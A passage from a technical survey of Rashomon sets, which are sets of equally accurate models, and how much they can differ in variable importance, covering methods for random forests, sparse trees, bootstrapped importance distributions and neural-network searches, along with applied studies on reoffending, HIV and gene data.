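Dong and Rudin also tried the method on features from a neural network. They ran 1,572 photographs of cats and dogs through a network already trained on other images, and used 61 of its 512 output features in logistic regressions. They sampled 417 good models and sorted them into four clusters by their reliance on the features. They then used one model from each cluster to change a photograph so that it looked more like a dog. Two of the models produced a dog's head above the animal's body, and the other two produced an eye there. The test varied only the final regression,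 so it does not show how much the network itself could have varied.

### Random forests

Sampling works for a logistic regression with a few coefficients, but a random forest may contain hundreds of trees with many splits each. Smith, Mansilla and Goulding, in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020), start from one trained forest and change it without changing its predictions on the data. To find the upper end of the range for $X_1$, their method takes two steps:

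1. At every split in every tree, check whether a split on $X_1$ would divide the cases in exactly the same way. If so, use $X_1$ there.
2. Group the trees that make the same prediction for every case. Replace each tree by the member of its group that relies most on $X_1$.

The new forest has the same loss as the old one, and its reliance on $X_1$ estimates the upper end. For the lower end, the method removes $X_1$ wherever another variable can make the same split, then picks the trees that rely on $X_1$ least. The computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of cases, whereas the kernel method of Fisher and colleagues slows down much more on large data sets.

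Each estimate is the reliance of an actual forest, so the true range is at least as wide as the estimated one. Smith and colleagues argue that the estimates approach the true ends of the range as the number of trees grows, and in their tests the estimates stabilized with a moderate number of trees. The basic method has a tolerance of zero, but they extend it to larger tolerances by also swapping trees whose predictions differ slightly.

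They checked the method on 1,000 artificial cases in which $A$ and $B$ together determine the outcome, as in the two-coin-flip example, and $C$ is a copy of $B$. Scrambling $A$ always lowers a perfect model's accuracy by 50 percentage points, while scrambling $B$ or $C$ can lower it by anywhere from 0 to 50, depending on the model. The method recovered all these values. The lower end is zero for both $B$ and $C$, but as with other near-copies, that does not justify discarding both.

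This matters for Smith and colleagues' analysis of breast cancer data, where the forests were about 96% accurate. For every variable, Smith and colleagues found an equally accurate forest that didn't need it. They left open which small sets of variables would be enough.

### Listing every good tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found every good model instead of a sample. They scored each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and accepted all trees with a score within, for example, 10% of the best. With ten yes-or-no variables and at most four questions in a row, there are more than $9\times10^{20}$ possible trees, too many to check one by one.

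Their program, TreeFARMS, builds trees from the top and calculates the lowest score that each unfinished tree could still reach. For the unfinished branches, it counts only unavoidable errors, which occur when cases with identical inputs have different outcomes. If this score is above the cutoff, the program discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it. It saves memory by storing subtrees with the same score together, since a set of millions of trees contains relatively few distinct scores.

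Multiplying Xin and colleagues' running times by the number of trees found per second gives the following numbers of trees. The tolerance is 10%, except for the voting records, where it is 15%.

| Data | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | Time | Good trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (ProPublica) | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
| Monk 2, an artificial puzzle | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million |
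| Coupons for bars | 1,913 | 15 | 4 minutes | 5 million |
| Coupons for expensive restaurants | 1,417 | 15 | 5 minutes | 440 million |
| Credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |

The size of the set depends heavily on the settings. On the reoffending data, halving the penalty per leaf and raising the tolerance to 15% gives about $10^{12}$ trees, too many to store. Xin and colleagues draw random samples from such sets. In their tests, sampling a quarter of the trees was usually enough to find the ends of the range, and 1 to 5% was often enough.

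With the complete list, Xin and colleagues could calculate MCR exactly by measuring every tree. On the bar coupon data, two variables for how often a person goes to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum reliance. On the reoffending data, variables for the number of prior offences had high maximums. They had split this number into inputs such as "none" and "more than three", which can partly replace each other in a tree. Shuffling one of these inputs alone also creates records in which the same defendant has both no prior offences and more than three.

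Comparison with the complete list also shows that other methods find little of the set. Xin and colleagues ran four other methods, including a random forest and a Bayesian method that samples trees, for about as long as TreeFARMS. On Monk 2, the Bayesian method found 488 distinct trees and the others found about 20,000, but most of these trees were not good enough to belong to the set.

### When the set itself is unstable

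The set of good models depends on the data set. In the small example with 40 cases, chance moves the best-fitting shift $d$ between the two weights by about 0.35 in either direction. At a tolerance of 0.1, the Rashomon set extends about 0.71 to each side of the best-fitting $d$. If the best-fitting $d$ is $-0.35$, the good models' reliance on $X_1$ ranges from 1.0 to about 4.5, and an analyst would report that a good model can ignore $X_1$. If it is 0.35, the range is about 1.9 to 7.6, and an analyst would report that every good model relies on $X_1$. With 1,000 cases, chance moves the best-fitting $d$ by only 0.07, so the problem mostly disappears.

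Donnelly and colleagues made this objection to both MCR and variable importance clouds after seeing how much the Rashomon set changed between resamples of 124 cases. Their answer, the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), takes the resampling into account:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, with as many cases as the original data.
2. Find all models whose loss on this sample is within the tolerance of the lowest loss on it.
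3. Measure the importance of variable $j$ to each of these models, on the same sample.
4. For each possible value $k$, calculate the share of the models whose importance is at most $k$.
5. Repeat for $B$ bootstrap samples and average the shares.

In symbols, with $\mathcal R_b$ for the Rashomon set of sample $b$ and $\phi_j$ for the measure of importance,

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\big|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\ \phi_j(f)\le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal R_b|}.$$

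The result is a distribution, from which an analyst can read an average, an interval or the share of models in which the variable matters at all. Each sample counts equally, however many models its set contains. A model that is good in many samples counts more than one that is good in few. The measure $\phi_j$ can be permutation importance, conditional importance or any other measure with a bounded range.

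The shares depend on how the analyst counts models, so they are not probabilities that a variable is important in the world. For example, a tree that splits on age and then on prior offences can make exactly the same predictions as one that splits in the reverse order, yet the two count as separate trees. For linear models, Donnelly and colleagues use a volume in the space of weights instead of a count, but using that volume is also a choice.

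### What the guarantees require

Donnelly and colleagues proved two results about RID. The first concerns the number of bootstrap samples. If

$$B\ge\frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac2\delta,$$

then for any given $k$ the estimated share is within $t$ of the average over all possible resamples, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $t=0.05$ and 95% confidence, this takes 738 samples. The bound needs no assumption about the model class, but it covers only the error from stopping after $B$ resamples. Further resampling can't correct for an unusual original data set.

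The other result links RID to the process that produced the data, but under much stricter conditions. The distribution of losses among models in the Rashomon sets must approach that of the true process, and models that match the true process in loss must also match it in importance. A class that is too simple fails the first condition, and so does a good class with a fixed tolerance, because the tolerance always allows some models that are worse than the truth. In the small example, a tolerance of 0.1 would keep the distribution wide even with unlimited data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* extended the approach to unmeasured inputs in 2025 by widening the tolerance further.

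### Tests on simulated data

The simulations used four artificial processes with 28 variables in all, some of which had no effect on the outcome. RID, using sparse decision trees, separated the useful variables from the useless ones without error. Four other methods did too, including variable importance clouds and the permutation importance of a random forest, so the test was too easy to show any difference between the five methods.

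A harder test checked whether an interval calculated from one data set would contain a variable's importance to the true function on 500 new data sets. The RID intervals did so 95% of the time. Every other method tested either misjudged which variables were useful or missed the true importance of at least one variable almost every time. However, measuring coverage alone favours wide intervals. The inputs were also independent in all four processes, so the test left out the correlations that make ranges widest.

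Donnelly and colleagues also generated 50 data sets from each process and measured how much the intervals from different data sets overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. On noisy data, the median overlap was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both MCR and variable importance clouds. RID is therefore more stable, but its intervals still vary noticeably between samples.

### A gene and HIV

The researchers then looked for genes related to the amount of HIV in infected cells. Such genes could be targets for drugs that reactivate dormant virus. From 74,031 cells, they took all 7,307 with a high amount of viral RNA and an equal number with a low amount. They kept the 100 variables that individually best separated the two groups, and applied RID with sparse trees and 738 bootstrap samples.

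The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. Nobody had linked it to HIV before, but a link is plausible because the gene can activate NF-κB, a protein complex that regulates HIV. Three other genes in the top ten had already been linked to the virus, which gives the ranking some credibility.

In 96.2% of Donnelly and colleagues' bootstrap samples, the MCR range for LINC00486 included zero, so nearly every sample had a good tree that gained nothing from the gene. RID shows that such trees were in the minority, which makes the gene a reasonable candidate for an experiment. The paper describes the result as strong evidence that good models need the gene, but its own figures show that they can do without it.

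The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them shows how the ranking varies with the choice of cells from these two people, but not how it would vary among patients. Choosing the 100 variables by their individual performance could have excluded genes that matter only in combination.

### Stand-ins among a thousand variables

Donnelly and colleagues noted that RID was limited to the few model classes whose Rashomon sets could be computed. In 2023, these were decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models such as logistic regression. When a generalised linear model can use only a few of the available variables, the hard part is choosing which ones. With 1,000 variables available and at most ten per model, there are more than $10^{23}$ combinations.

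*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* searches these combinations much as TreeFARMS searches trees. Each step either requires a variable or excludes it, then calculates a lower bound on the loss of any model that fits the choices so far. An ordinary search for the best model discards a branch when this bound reaches the best loss found so far. To collect the Rashomon set, the program discards a branch only when the bound is above the cutoff. Processing thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor makes this feasible. In a test with 1,000 variables, the program took eight minutes to find the best logistic regression and prove it optimal, while three other solvers had not finished after three hours.

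In these simulated data, mentioned earlier, the variables with high reliance in the 1,000 best models closely matched those in the equation. The main exception was variable 599, which appeared in place of 600. The two had a correlation of 0.9 and similar importance scores, which suggests they were almost interchangeable. An analyst who saw only the best model would have no reason to suspect that 600 was the variable in the equation. The pool shows both candidates, although the data hardly favour either.

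The importance score here is the rise in loss when a variable's contribution to the prediction is set to zero. Since the variables have a mean of zero, this is Moody's mean substitution rather than permutation. The pool was limited to 1,000 models, so it may leave out many others within the 10% tolerance, and the true ranges may be wider.

### More than one class of model

All these methods fix the model class, but analysts usually try several classes and keep the most accurate model. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends Rashomon sets to cover this whole procedure. CASH stands for "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization", where a hyperparameter is a setting the analyst chooses before training, such as the number of hidden units. A CASHomon set contains every model that the chosen training methods can produce from the data, under any allowed settings,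 provided its loss is within the tolerance of the best model's across all the classes.

This adds models from other classes to the set, but it can also exclude models that counted as good within their own class, because a better class lowers the cutoff on loss. For the earlier process $Y=X_1^2+X_2+\text{noise}$, no linear model relies on $X_1$, although the true function has a reliance of 5. The best linear model has a loss of 3. Once the class includes squares, the best loss falls to 1 and no linear model qualifies at a tolerance of 0.1, so the new range does not overlap the old one.

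Training and testing every combination of method and settings would take too long, so Ewald and colleagues train some of them and fit a statistical model that predicts the loss of the rest, with a margin of uncertainty. The cutoff is also uncertain because it depends on the best loss, which is still unknown. At each step, their algorithm tries the settings that most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best and which models are below the cutoff. On average over nine data sets, it identified the members of the set more accurately than random trials or an ordinary search for the best model.

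The study covered decision trees, boosted trees, small neural networks, support vector machines and penalised linear models, with a tolerance of 5%. On the reoffending data, every class had models accurate enough to be included, among them 178 boosted-tree models and 66 neural networks. On the breast cancer and car ratings data, the sparse trees that TreeFARMS lists were not accurate enough to be included. An analyst who used only TreeFARMS on that data would have described how important variables were to those trees, even though more accurate models were available.

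The importances changed as well. Ewald and colleagues scaled the permutation importances so that the top variable in each model scored 1. The variable "no prior offences" scored close to 0 or close to 1 in most of the trees from TreeFARMS, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the CASHomon set. A likely reason is that a small tree has room for only one or two of the overlapping variables about prior offences, while a larger model can spread its reliance over all of them. If so, the extreme scores were a result of the trees' small size rather than the data.

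However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model class, because TreeFARMS evaluated trees by their error rate and number of leaves, whereas the CASHomon set used the squared error of predicted probabilities. The number of models from each class also depends on which settings the algorithm tried, so the presence of 178 boosted-tree models does not make their estimates of variable importance more likely to be right.

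A CASHomon set, like de Oña and Garrido's group of 50 networks, includes only models that training produces. The 66 neural networks therefore don't set an upper limit on how much a good network could rely on race or any other input.

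## From 2022: searching among neural networks that predict equally well

Analysts can calculate the range of reliance exactly for linear models and list every good sparse tree, but they can neither calculate the range exactly nor list every good model for neural networks. According to *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising Rashomon sets, researchers can list the whole set for decision trees and additive models but have only incomplete samples for networks. Since 2022, several groups have therefore looked for individual networks that predict about as well as a given one but use the inputs differently.

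### Why networks are the hard case

Training a network with hidden units is not a convex problem, so the starting weights determine which low point of the loss it reaches. From that point alone, we cannot tell whether another network predicts equally well but relies very differently on $X_1$. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes computing the full Rashomon set as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem.

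Even counting good networks is difficult because, as Sarle pointed out, different weights can give the same function. In a network with ten hidden tanh units, swapping units and reversing signs gives $10!\times2^{10}$ equivalent settings of the weights, or about 3.7 billion. With rectifiers there are infinitely many, because multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weight out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

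The choice of data for measuring loss also matters more for large networks than for simple models. A large network can fit its training cases almost perfectly, so a cutoff on training loss would include networks that predict new cases badly. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of how models interpret traffic scenes, defines the set by loss on validation cases.

### A search can only widen the range

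Let $S$ be the good networks that a search has found. They are part of the full Rashomon set $\mathcal R$, so

$$\min_{\mathcal R}MR\ \le\ \min_S MR\ \le\ \max_S MR\ \le\ \max_{\mathcal R}MR.$$

*Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) states as a theorem that a sampled Rashomon set is a subset of the full one. Each new network added to the sample can widen the known range of importance values but never narrow it.

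A search can therefore prove that an accurate network with low or high reliance on a variable exists, but not that no such network exists. Finding one accurate network that doesn't use race shows that accurate prediction doesn't require race, barring sampling error in the network's measured loss. But even if a search finds a thousand accurate networks that all use race, there may be another that doesn't.

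Training on the weighted loss used for MCR does not remove this limit. The bound $h/c-\gamma$ depends on the true minimum $h$, and gradient descent on a network may stop above it. Suppose that in the small example, with $\gamma=3.5$ and a cutoff of $c=1.1$, training got stuck at $x_1+x_2$. The weighted sum would be $3.5+3=6.5$, giving a supposed lower bound of $6.5/1.1-3.5=2.41$. But $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ is a good model with a reliance of 1.52, which is below that bound.

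### New seeds, altered weights and dropout

The simplest search trains the network again from new random weights, which requires a full training run each time. If 100 independently trained networks all have a reliance above 2, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of the networks that this procedure produces fall below 2. This does not rule out a lower reliance in good networks that the procedure rarely or never produces.

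In 2022, Hsu and Calmon instead altered the weights of a trained network. They moved the weights in the direction that most changes the prediction for a chosen case, and stopped when the loss reached the cutoff. They summarised how much the predictions of good models conflict with a measure called Rashomon capacity. Under the definition given in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026), the capacity is 1 if all good models assign a case the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if each class has a good model that assigns it a probability of 1. If the most extreme good models put a defendant's risk at 10% and 90%, the capacity is 1.44.

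An analyst can use the same search to look for a variable's highest and lowest importance by following the gradient of reliance instead of the gradient of a prediction. The search doesn't require full retraining, but it covers only the networks it can reach from one trained network without crossing the cutoff.

Choosing the direction matters because random changes to the weights explore little of the possible range of reliance. For example, a network with six inputs and 100 hidden units has 801 weights. If the good networks around it fill an ellipsoid and reliance depends on one direction within it, the position of a randomly drawn network along that direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{803}$, or 3.5%, of the distance to the edge. The farthest of a hundred random draws would typically be less than a tenth of the way to the edge.

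In 2024, Hsu and colleagues proposed using dropout at prediction time. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, and most analysts use it only during training. Each random pattern turns a trained network into a slightly different one, and the analyst keeps those below the cutoff. Each candidate requires only one run over the data. This method was also designed to find conflicting predictions.

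The range of importance values found with dropout depends on how the trained network arranges its calculation. Suppose a large network computes $x_1+x_2$ with many hidden units that all receive the two inputs with equal weights. Whichever units dropout removes, the output still depends only on the sum, so the network always relies equally on $X_1$ and $X_2$. Another network might compute the same function with separate units for each input. Removing more of the units for $X_1$ than for $X_2$ would then make the network rely less on $X_1$ relative to $X_2$, so dropout would give a wider range for the same function.

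### Masking the inputs

Li and Barnard (2022), in *Variance Tolerance Factors For Interpreting All Neural Networks*, leave the trained weights alone and rescale the inputs. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network and freeze its weights.
2. Multiply each input $x_j$ by a new number $m_j$ before it enters the network. Together these numbers form the mask.
3. Start every $m_j$ at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so that the network receives almost no information.
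4. Train only the mask until the loss is back to its original level.
5. Repeat with new starting values.

The variance tolerance factor of input $j$ is $|m_j-1|$. If the network needs an input, its mask value should return to about 1, while the value for a useless input can end up elsewhere. A small factor therefore indicates an important input. Because single runs vary, Li and Barnard rank inputs by a score that combines many runs:

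$$v_j=\frac{\text{mean}(m_j)}{\text{mean}(|m_j-1|)\times\text{sd}(m_j)}.$$

They tested the method on networks and on simpler models. For a linear model of Boston house prices with 13 inputs, they trained the mask 250 times. Each run took about 175 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for the original model. For a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, they trained the mask 800 times and ranked all 784 pixels. Networks trained on the top-ranked pixels were more accurate than those trained on pixels chosen by most other methods, including permutation.

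That result shows that the ranking is useful for discarding pixels. It doesn't show how importance varies over the "all neural networks" in the title, because every mask is applied to the same frozen network. Multiplying $x_j$ by $m_j$ has the same effect as multiplying all of that input's first-layer weights by $m_j$. Each masked network therefore belongs to the model class, but in the network with 801 weights and six inputs, masks can change the weights in only six directions.

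Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, used masks to find ranges. Starting with every mask value at 1, their algorithm raises one value in small steps until the loss reaches the cutoff, then does the same downwards, and repeats this for each input. It needs no training, only repeated runs of the network. They then combine the masks to see how the interaction between two inputs varies. If $\varphi$ is the rise in loss from scrambling, the interaction score is

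$$\varphi_{\{i,j\}}-\varphi_i-\varphi_j.$$

On the reoffending data from ProPublica, they compared this search with altering the weights and with retraining from new seeds, using a small neural network and a tolerance of 0.05. For the five pairs of inputs that include age, the masks gave ranges of interaction 8 to 13 times as wide as those from altered weights, and 85 to 206 times as wide as those from new seeds. All the scores were tiny, at most 0.003 in size. The narrow ranges from new seeds contrast with the large swings that de Oña and Garrido saw across 50 networks. A likely reason is that the data have thousands of cases and only a few simple inputs, so training gives similar results each time.

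They also repeated Dong and Rudin's analysis of logistic regressions on these data, with the same tolerance:

| Variable | Reliance found by Dong and Rudin's sampling | Reliance found by masks |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.988–1.116 | 1.123–1.372 |
| Juvenile record | 0.992–1.097 | 1.278–1.390 |
| Age | 0.987–1.060 | 1.072–1.141 |
| Current charge | 0.990–1.021 | 1.004–1.095 |
| Race | 0.994–1.037 | 0.919–1.007 |
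| Gender | 0.989–1.032 | 0.900–0.986 |

The two methods' ranges don't overlap for four of the six variables, though five of the ranges from masks are wider and Li and colleagues call the mask results promising. If both methods measured the same thing on the same Rashomon set, each missed a large part of that set, and the true range for prior offences is at least 0.988 to 1.372. Alternatively, the methods may have used different losses or reference models. In either case, neither column can safely be read as the full range.

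Correlation between inputs can also produce a nonzero interaction score when the inputs don't interact. The network $x_1+x_2$ in the small example only adds its inputs, so they don't interact. Scrambling either input alone raises the loss by 2, and scrambling them together as pairs raises it by 7.6. The interaction score is therefore $7.6 - 2 - 2 = 3.6$, all of it due to the correlation.

In a test on artificial data, a network predicted well but was barely better than chance at identifying which inputs interacted. The search then found good networks in which every pair's score exceeded the detection threshold, including pairs that do not interact in the true function. Li and colleagues present this as a way to recover interactions that one network has missed. But if every pair can exceed the threshold, a high score is not evidence that a pair interacts in the process that produced the data.

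### How much of the range the searches find

The small example shows how far a search can fall short, because the full range for linear models is known. With a tolerance of 0.1, the different searches give:

| Search | Range of reliance on $X_1$ |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation over all linear models | 1.19–6.08 |
| New seeds, training to the end | 3.00 only |
| New seeds, stopping early (the two runs described earlier) | 1.76–4.65 |
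| Masks trained from near zero | 2.81–3.19 at most |
| One mask value changed at a time | 2.24–3.39 |

Masks trained from near zero cover little of the range because the two values start almost equal and training raises them together. Changing one value at a time also misses most of the range. Raising the weight of $X_1$ alone soon reduces accuracy too much, but lowering the weight of $X_2$ at the same time would make up for most of that reduction. Changing one value at a time finds the range that would be correct if the inputs were independent.

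When inputs are correlated, an input's importance reaches its extremes in directions that change several inputs at once. This contradicts a theorem in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, which generalises the mask search to any kind of model. According to the theorem, the extremes are reached when the search moves along the input's own direction.

The reference network also limits which models the search can find. Suppose that training had produced $2x_1$, which has a loss of 1.2. No mask can give $X_2$ any weight, so the search would find no good model that uses $X_2$, although $x_1+x_2$ predicts better. Li and colleagues argue that for every good model, some mask on the reference network gives about the same loss. Even if they are right, models with the same loss can rely on a variable to different degrees. Running the search from several separately trained networks would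 help, but it would require training each of them.

Li and colleagues propose judging a search by the share of the models it examines that are good, and by the total width of the ranges of importance it finds. Width is a useful criterion because, as long as every model is good, a wider range is always closer to the true one. They also want a search to avoid models with identical importances. In a later version, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng ask for a small set of good models with diverse attributions. Such a set is useful for finding extremes, but the share of its models that rely on a variable has no meaning, because the method chose them to be different.

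### Which kind of randomness matters

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three of the random choices involved in training a network: the starting weights, the order of the training cases and the pattern of dropout. They varied each one while keeping the other two fixed, and in a fourth condition they varied all three. For each condition they trained 100 networks on each of five data sets, at four batch sizes. They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units for the three tabular data sets and a 20-layer convolutional network for the two image data sets.

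A network counted as good if its test accuracy was within a set tolerance, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, of the best in its pool. On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually produced the fewest good networks, because their accuracy varied more. On recordings of spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 points with different starting weights and 0.8 to 1.2 with the other two sources of variation.

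Yet the networks in these smaller sets disagreed more. Apicella and colleagues counted the test cases on which at least two good networks gave different answers. The smaller sets had higher counts even though adding networks to a set can only raise the count. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the good networks disagreed on up to about half of the cases. On photographs of clothing, the figure was usually below 20%.

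To compare explanations, they took pairs of good networks that gave the same answer for a case and measured how many top-ranked inputs the two shared. They used four ways of scoring inputs for a single case, including plain derivatives and integrated gradients. On the tabular data, networks generally shared the fewest top-ranked inputs when their starting weights differed, and usually shared more when the case order or dropout pattern differed instead. When all three varied, the results resembled those for starting weights alone.

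On the images, the differences between the sources were smaller, and the agreement hardly changed with the tolerance. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely with images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, however many inputs there are. The experiment also used different kinds of network for the tables and the images, so it can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the network.

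These scores describe single predictions and don't measure the rise in loss, so they don't give a range of reliance. The authors also acknowledge that their sets contain only networks their training procedures can reach. They recommend that analysts who average explanations over networks also report how often each input ranks among the top inputs.

### Agreement among automatically chosen models

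Many analysts let software choose the model. Woźnica and colleagues studied two such programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. They were concerned about "x-hacking", in which someone picks one of several accurate models because its explanation suits them. To measure the opportunity for this, they found the variable that was among the $k$ most important in the largest share of good models, and subtracted that share from 1. A score of 0.6 means that no variable is in the top $k$ for more than 40% of the good models.

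With small tolerances, the score was close to zero for most data sets with AutoGluon, but higher and more variable with H2O. With both tools, it rose as the tolerance increased. A score of zero only requires the models to agree on one variable. For example, all of them could rank income in the top three but disagree about the other two places. The paper therefore overstates how reassuring a score of zero is when it says that this leaves no room for manipulation.

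The comparison between the programs is also uncertain, because memory problems limited H2O to at most 20 models and the two programs calculated importance differently. The scores for H2O's neural networks came from the weights, while those for most other models came from permutation.

AutoGluon's sets of good models consisted mainly of tree-based models, and H2O's mainly of boosted trees. Neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's good models at a tolerance of 1% and 29.9% at 15%. The study therefore shows how much explanations can vary in everyday practice, but provides little evidence about how much they vary among neural networks.

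### A setting that chose the genes

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) traced disagreement over which genes matter most to the strength of the penalty on large weights, which analysts choose themselves. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 penalty strengths for each of 100 divisions of the patients. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but in none for weakly penalised models. The gene CCK was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 divisions and for weakly penalised models in 87.

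A likely reason is that the weights measure different things in the two kinds of model. With a very strong penalty, each weight is nearly proportional to the gene's own association with the outcome, while with a weak penalty it depends more on what the gene adds to the others. The doctor's two questions about biomarkers differ in the same way.

Researchers often train models over a grid of penalties, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 350 analysts who centred their grids at different penalty strengths. The centre of the grid largely determined which single model the reported list resembled most, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With a conventional grid, the list shared 41 of its 50 genes with its closest model, and none of 50 simulated reports included HMGCS2. A conventional grid recovered about three of the 11 genes found only by the most strongly penalised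 models, while a grid centred on those models recovered about nine.

The averaging kept the signs of the scores, so a gene's scores could cancel out if it raised the prediction in some models and lowered it in others. Averaging absolute values might have preserved more genes, but the simulation did not test this.

Bensmail used neural networks only as a side check, retraining a deep network on the same data from different seeds. The explanations were similar for most of the networks, but nearly the opposite for a minority. Part of this reversal may be an artefact, because the explanations concerned the network's score for one class. A network with a separate score for each class can lower both scores together without changing its prediction. The finding about penalty grids therefore applies to logistic regression, and a network's settings may not act in the same orderly way.

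### Pixels and words

Networks are most useful for images and text, where a single variable's importance is least meaningful. Neighbouring pixels are near-copies, so conditional and drop-and-refit scores are close to zero for almost all of them. Shuffling one pixel freely creates specks that real photographs rarely contain. A pixel's position also has no fixed meaning, since the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. The handwritten digits that Li and Barnard used are an unusually favourable case, because every digit is centred and about the same size.

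Segments of an image are more meaningful units than single pixels. Li and colleagues divided a photograph of a dog and a cat into segments and applied masks to a vision transformer. The dog's forehead was the most important segment for recognising a dog, but it was not in the top five when they ranked segments by their interactions. However, model reliance across a data set is undefined for these segments, because no other photograph has the same segments to exchange with them.

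Words keep more of their meaning from one text to another, but there are many of them and most are rare. Li and Barnard applied their method to film reviews, limited to the 2,000 most common words, and trained the mask 2,000 times. They concede that this becomes impractical for a large vocabulary. Like permutation, their method also favoured frequent words, even uninformative ones. Any measure based on average loss has this tendency, because deleting a word that occurs in 1% of reviews can change the error rate by at most one percentage point, even if the word decides the prediction for all of them. A single score also can't show that a word such as "good" has a different effect after "not".

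One way to avoid these problems is to give every model the same meaningful variables from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fixes a library of concepts before training and forces each language model to build its output from those concepts. Analysts could then compare how much different models rely on the same concept. Two equally accurate models might still weigh the concepts differently. The comparison would also cover only models built this way, not the ordinary language models that most people use.
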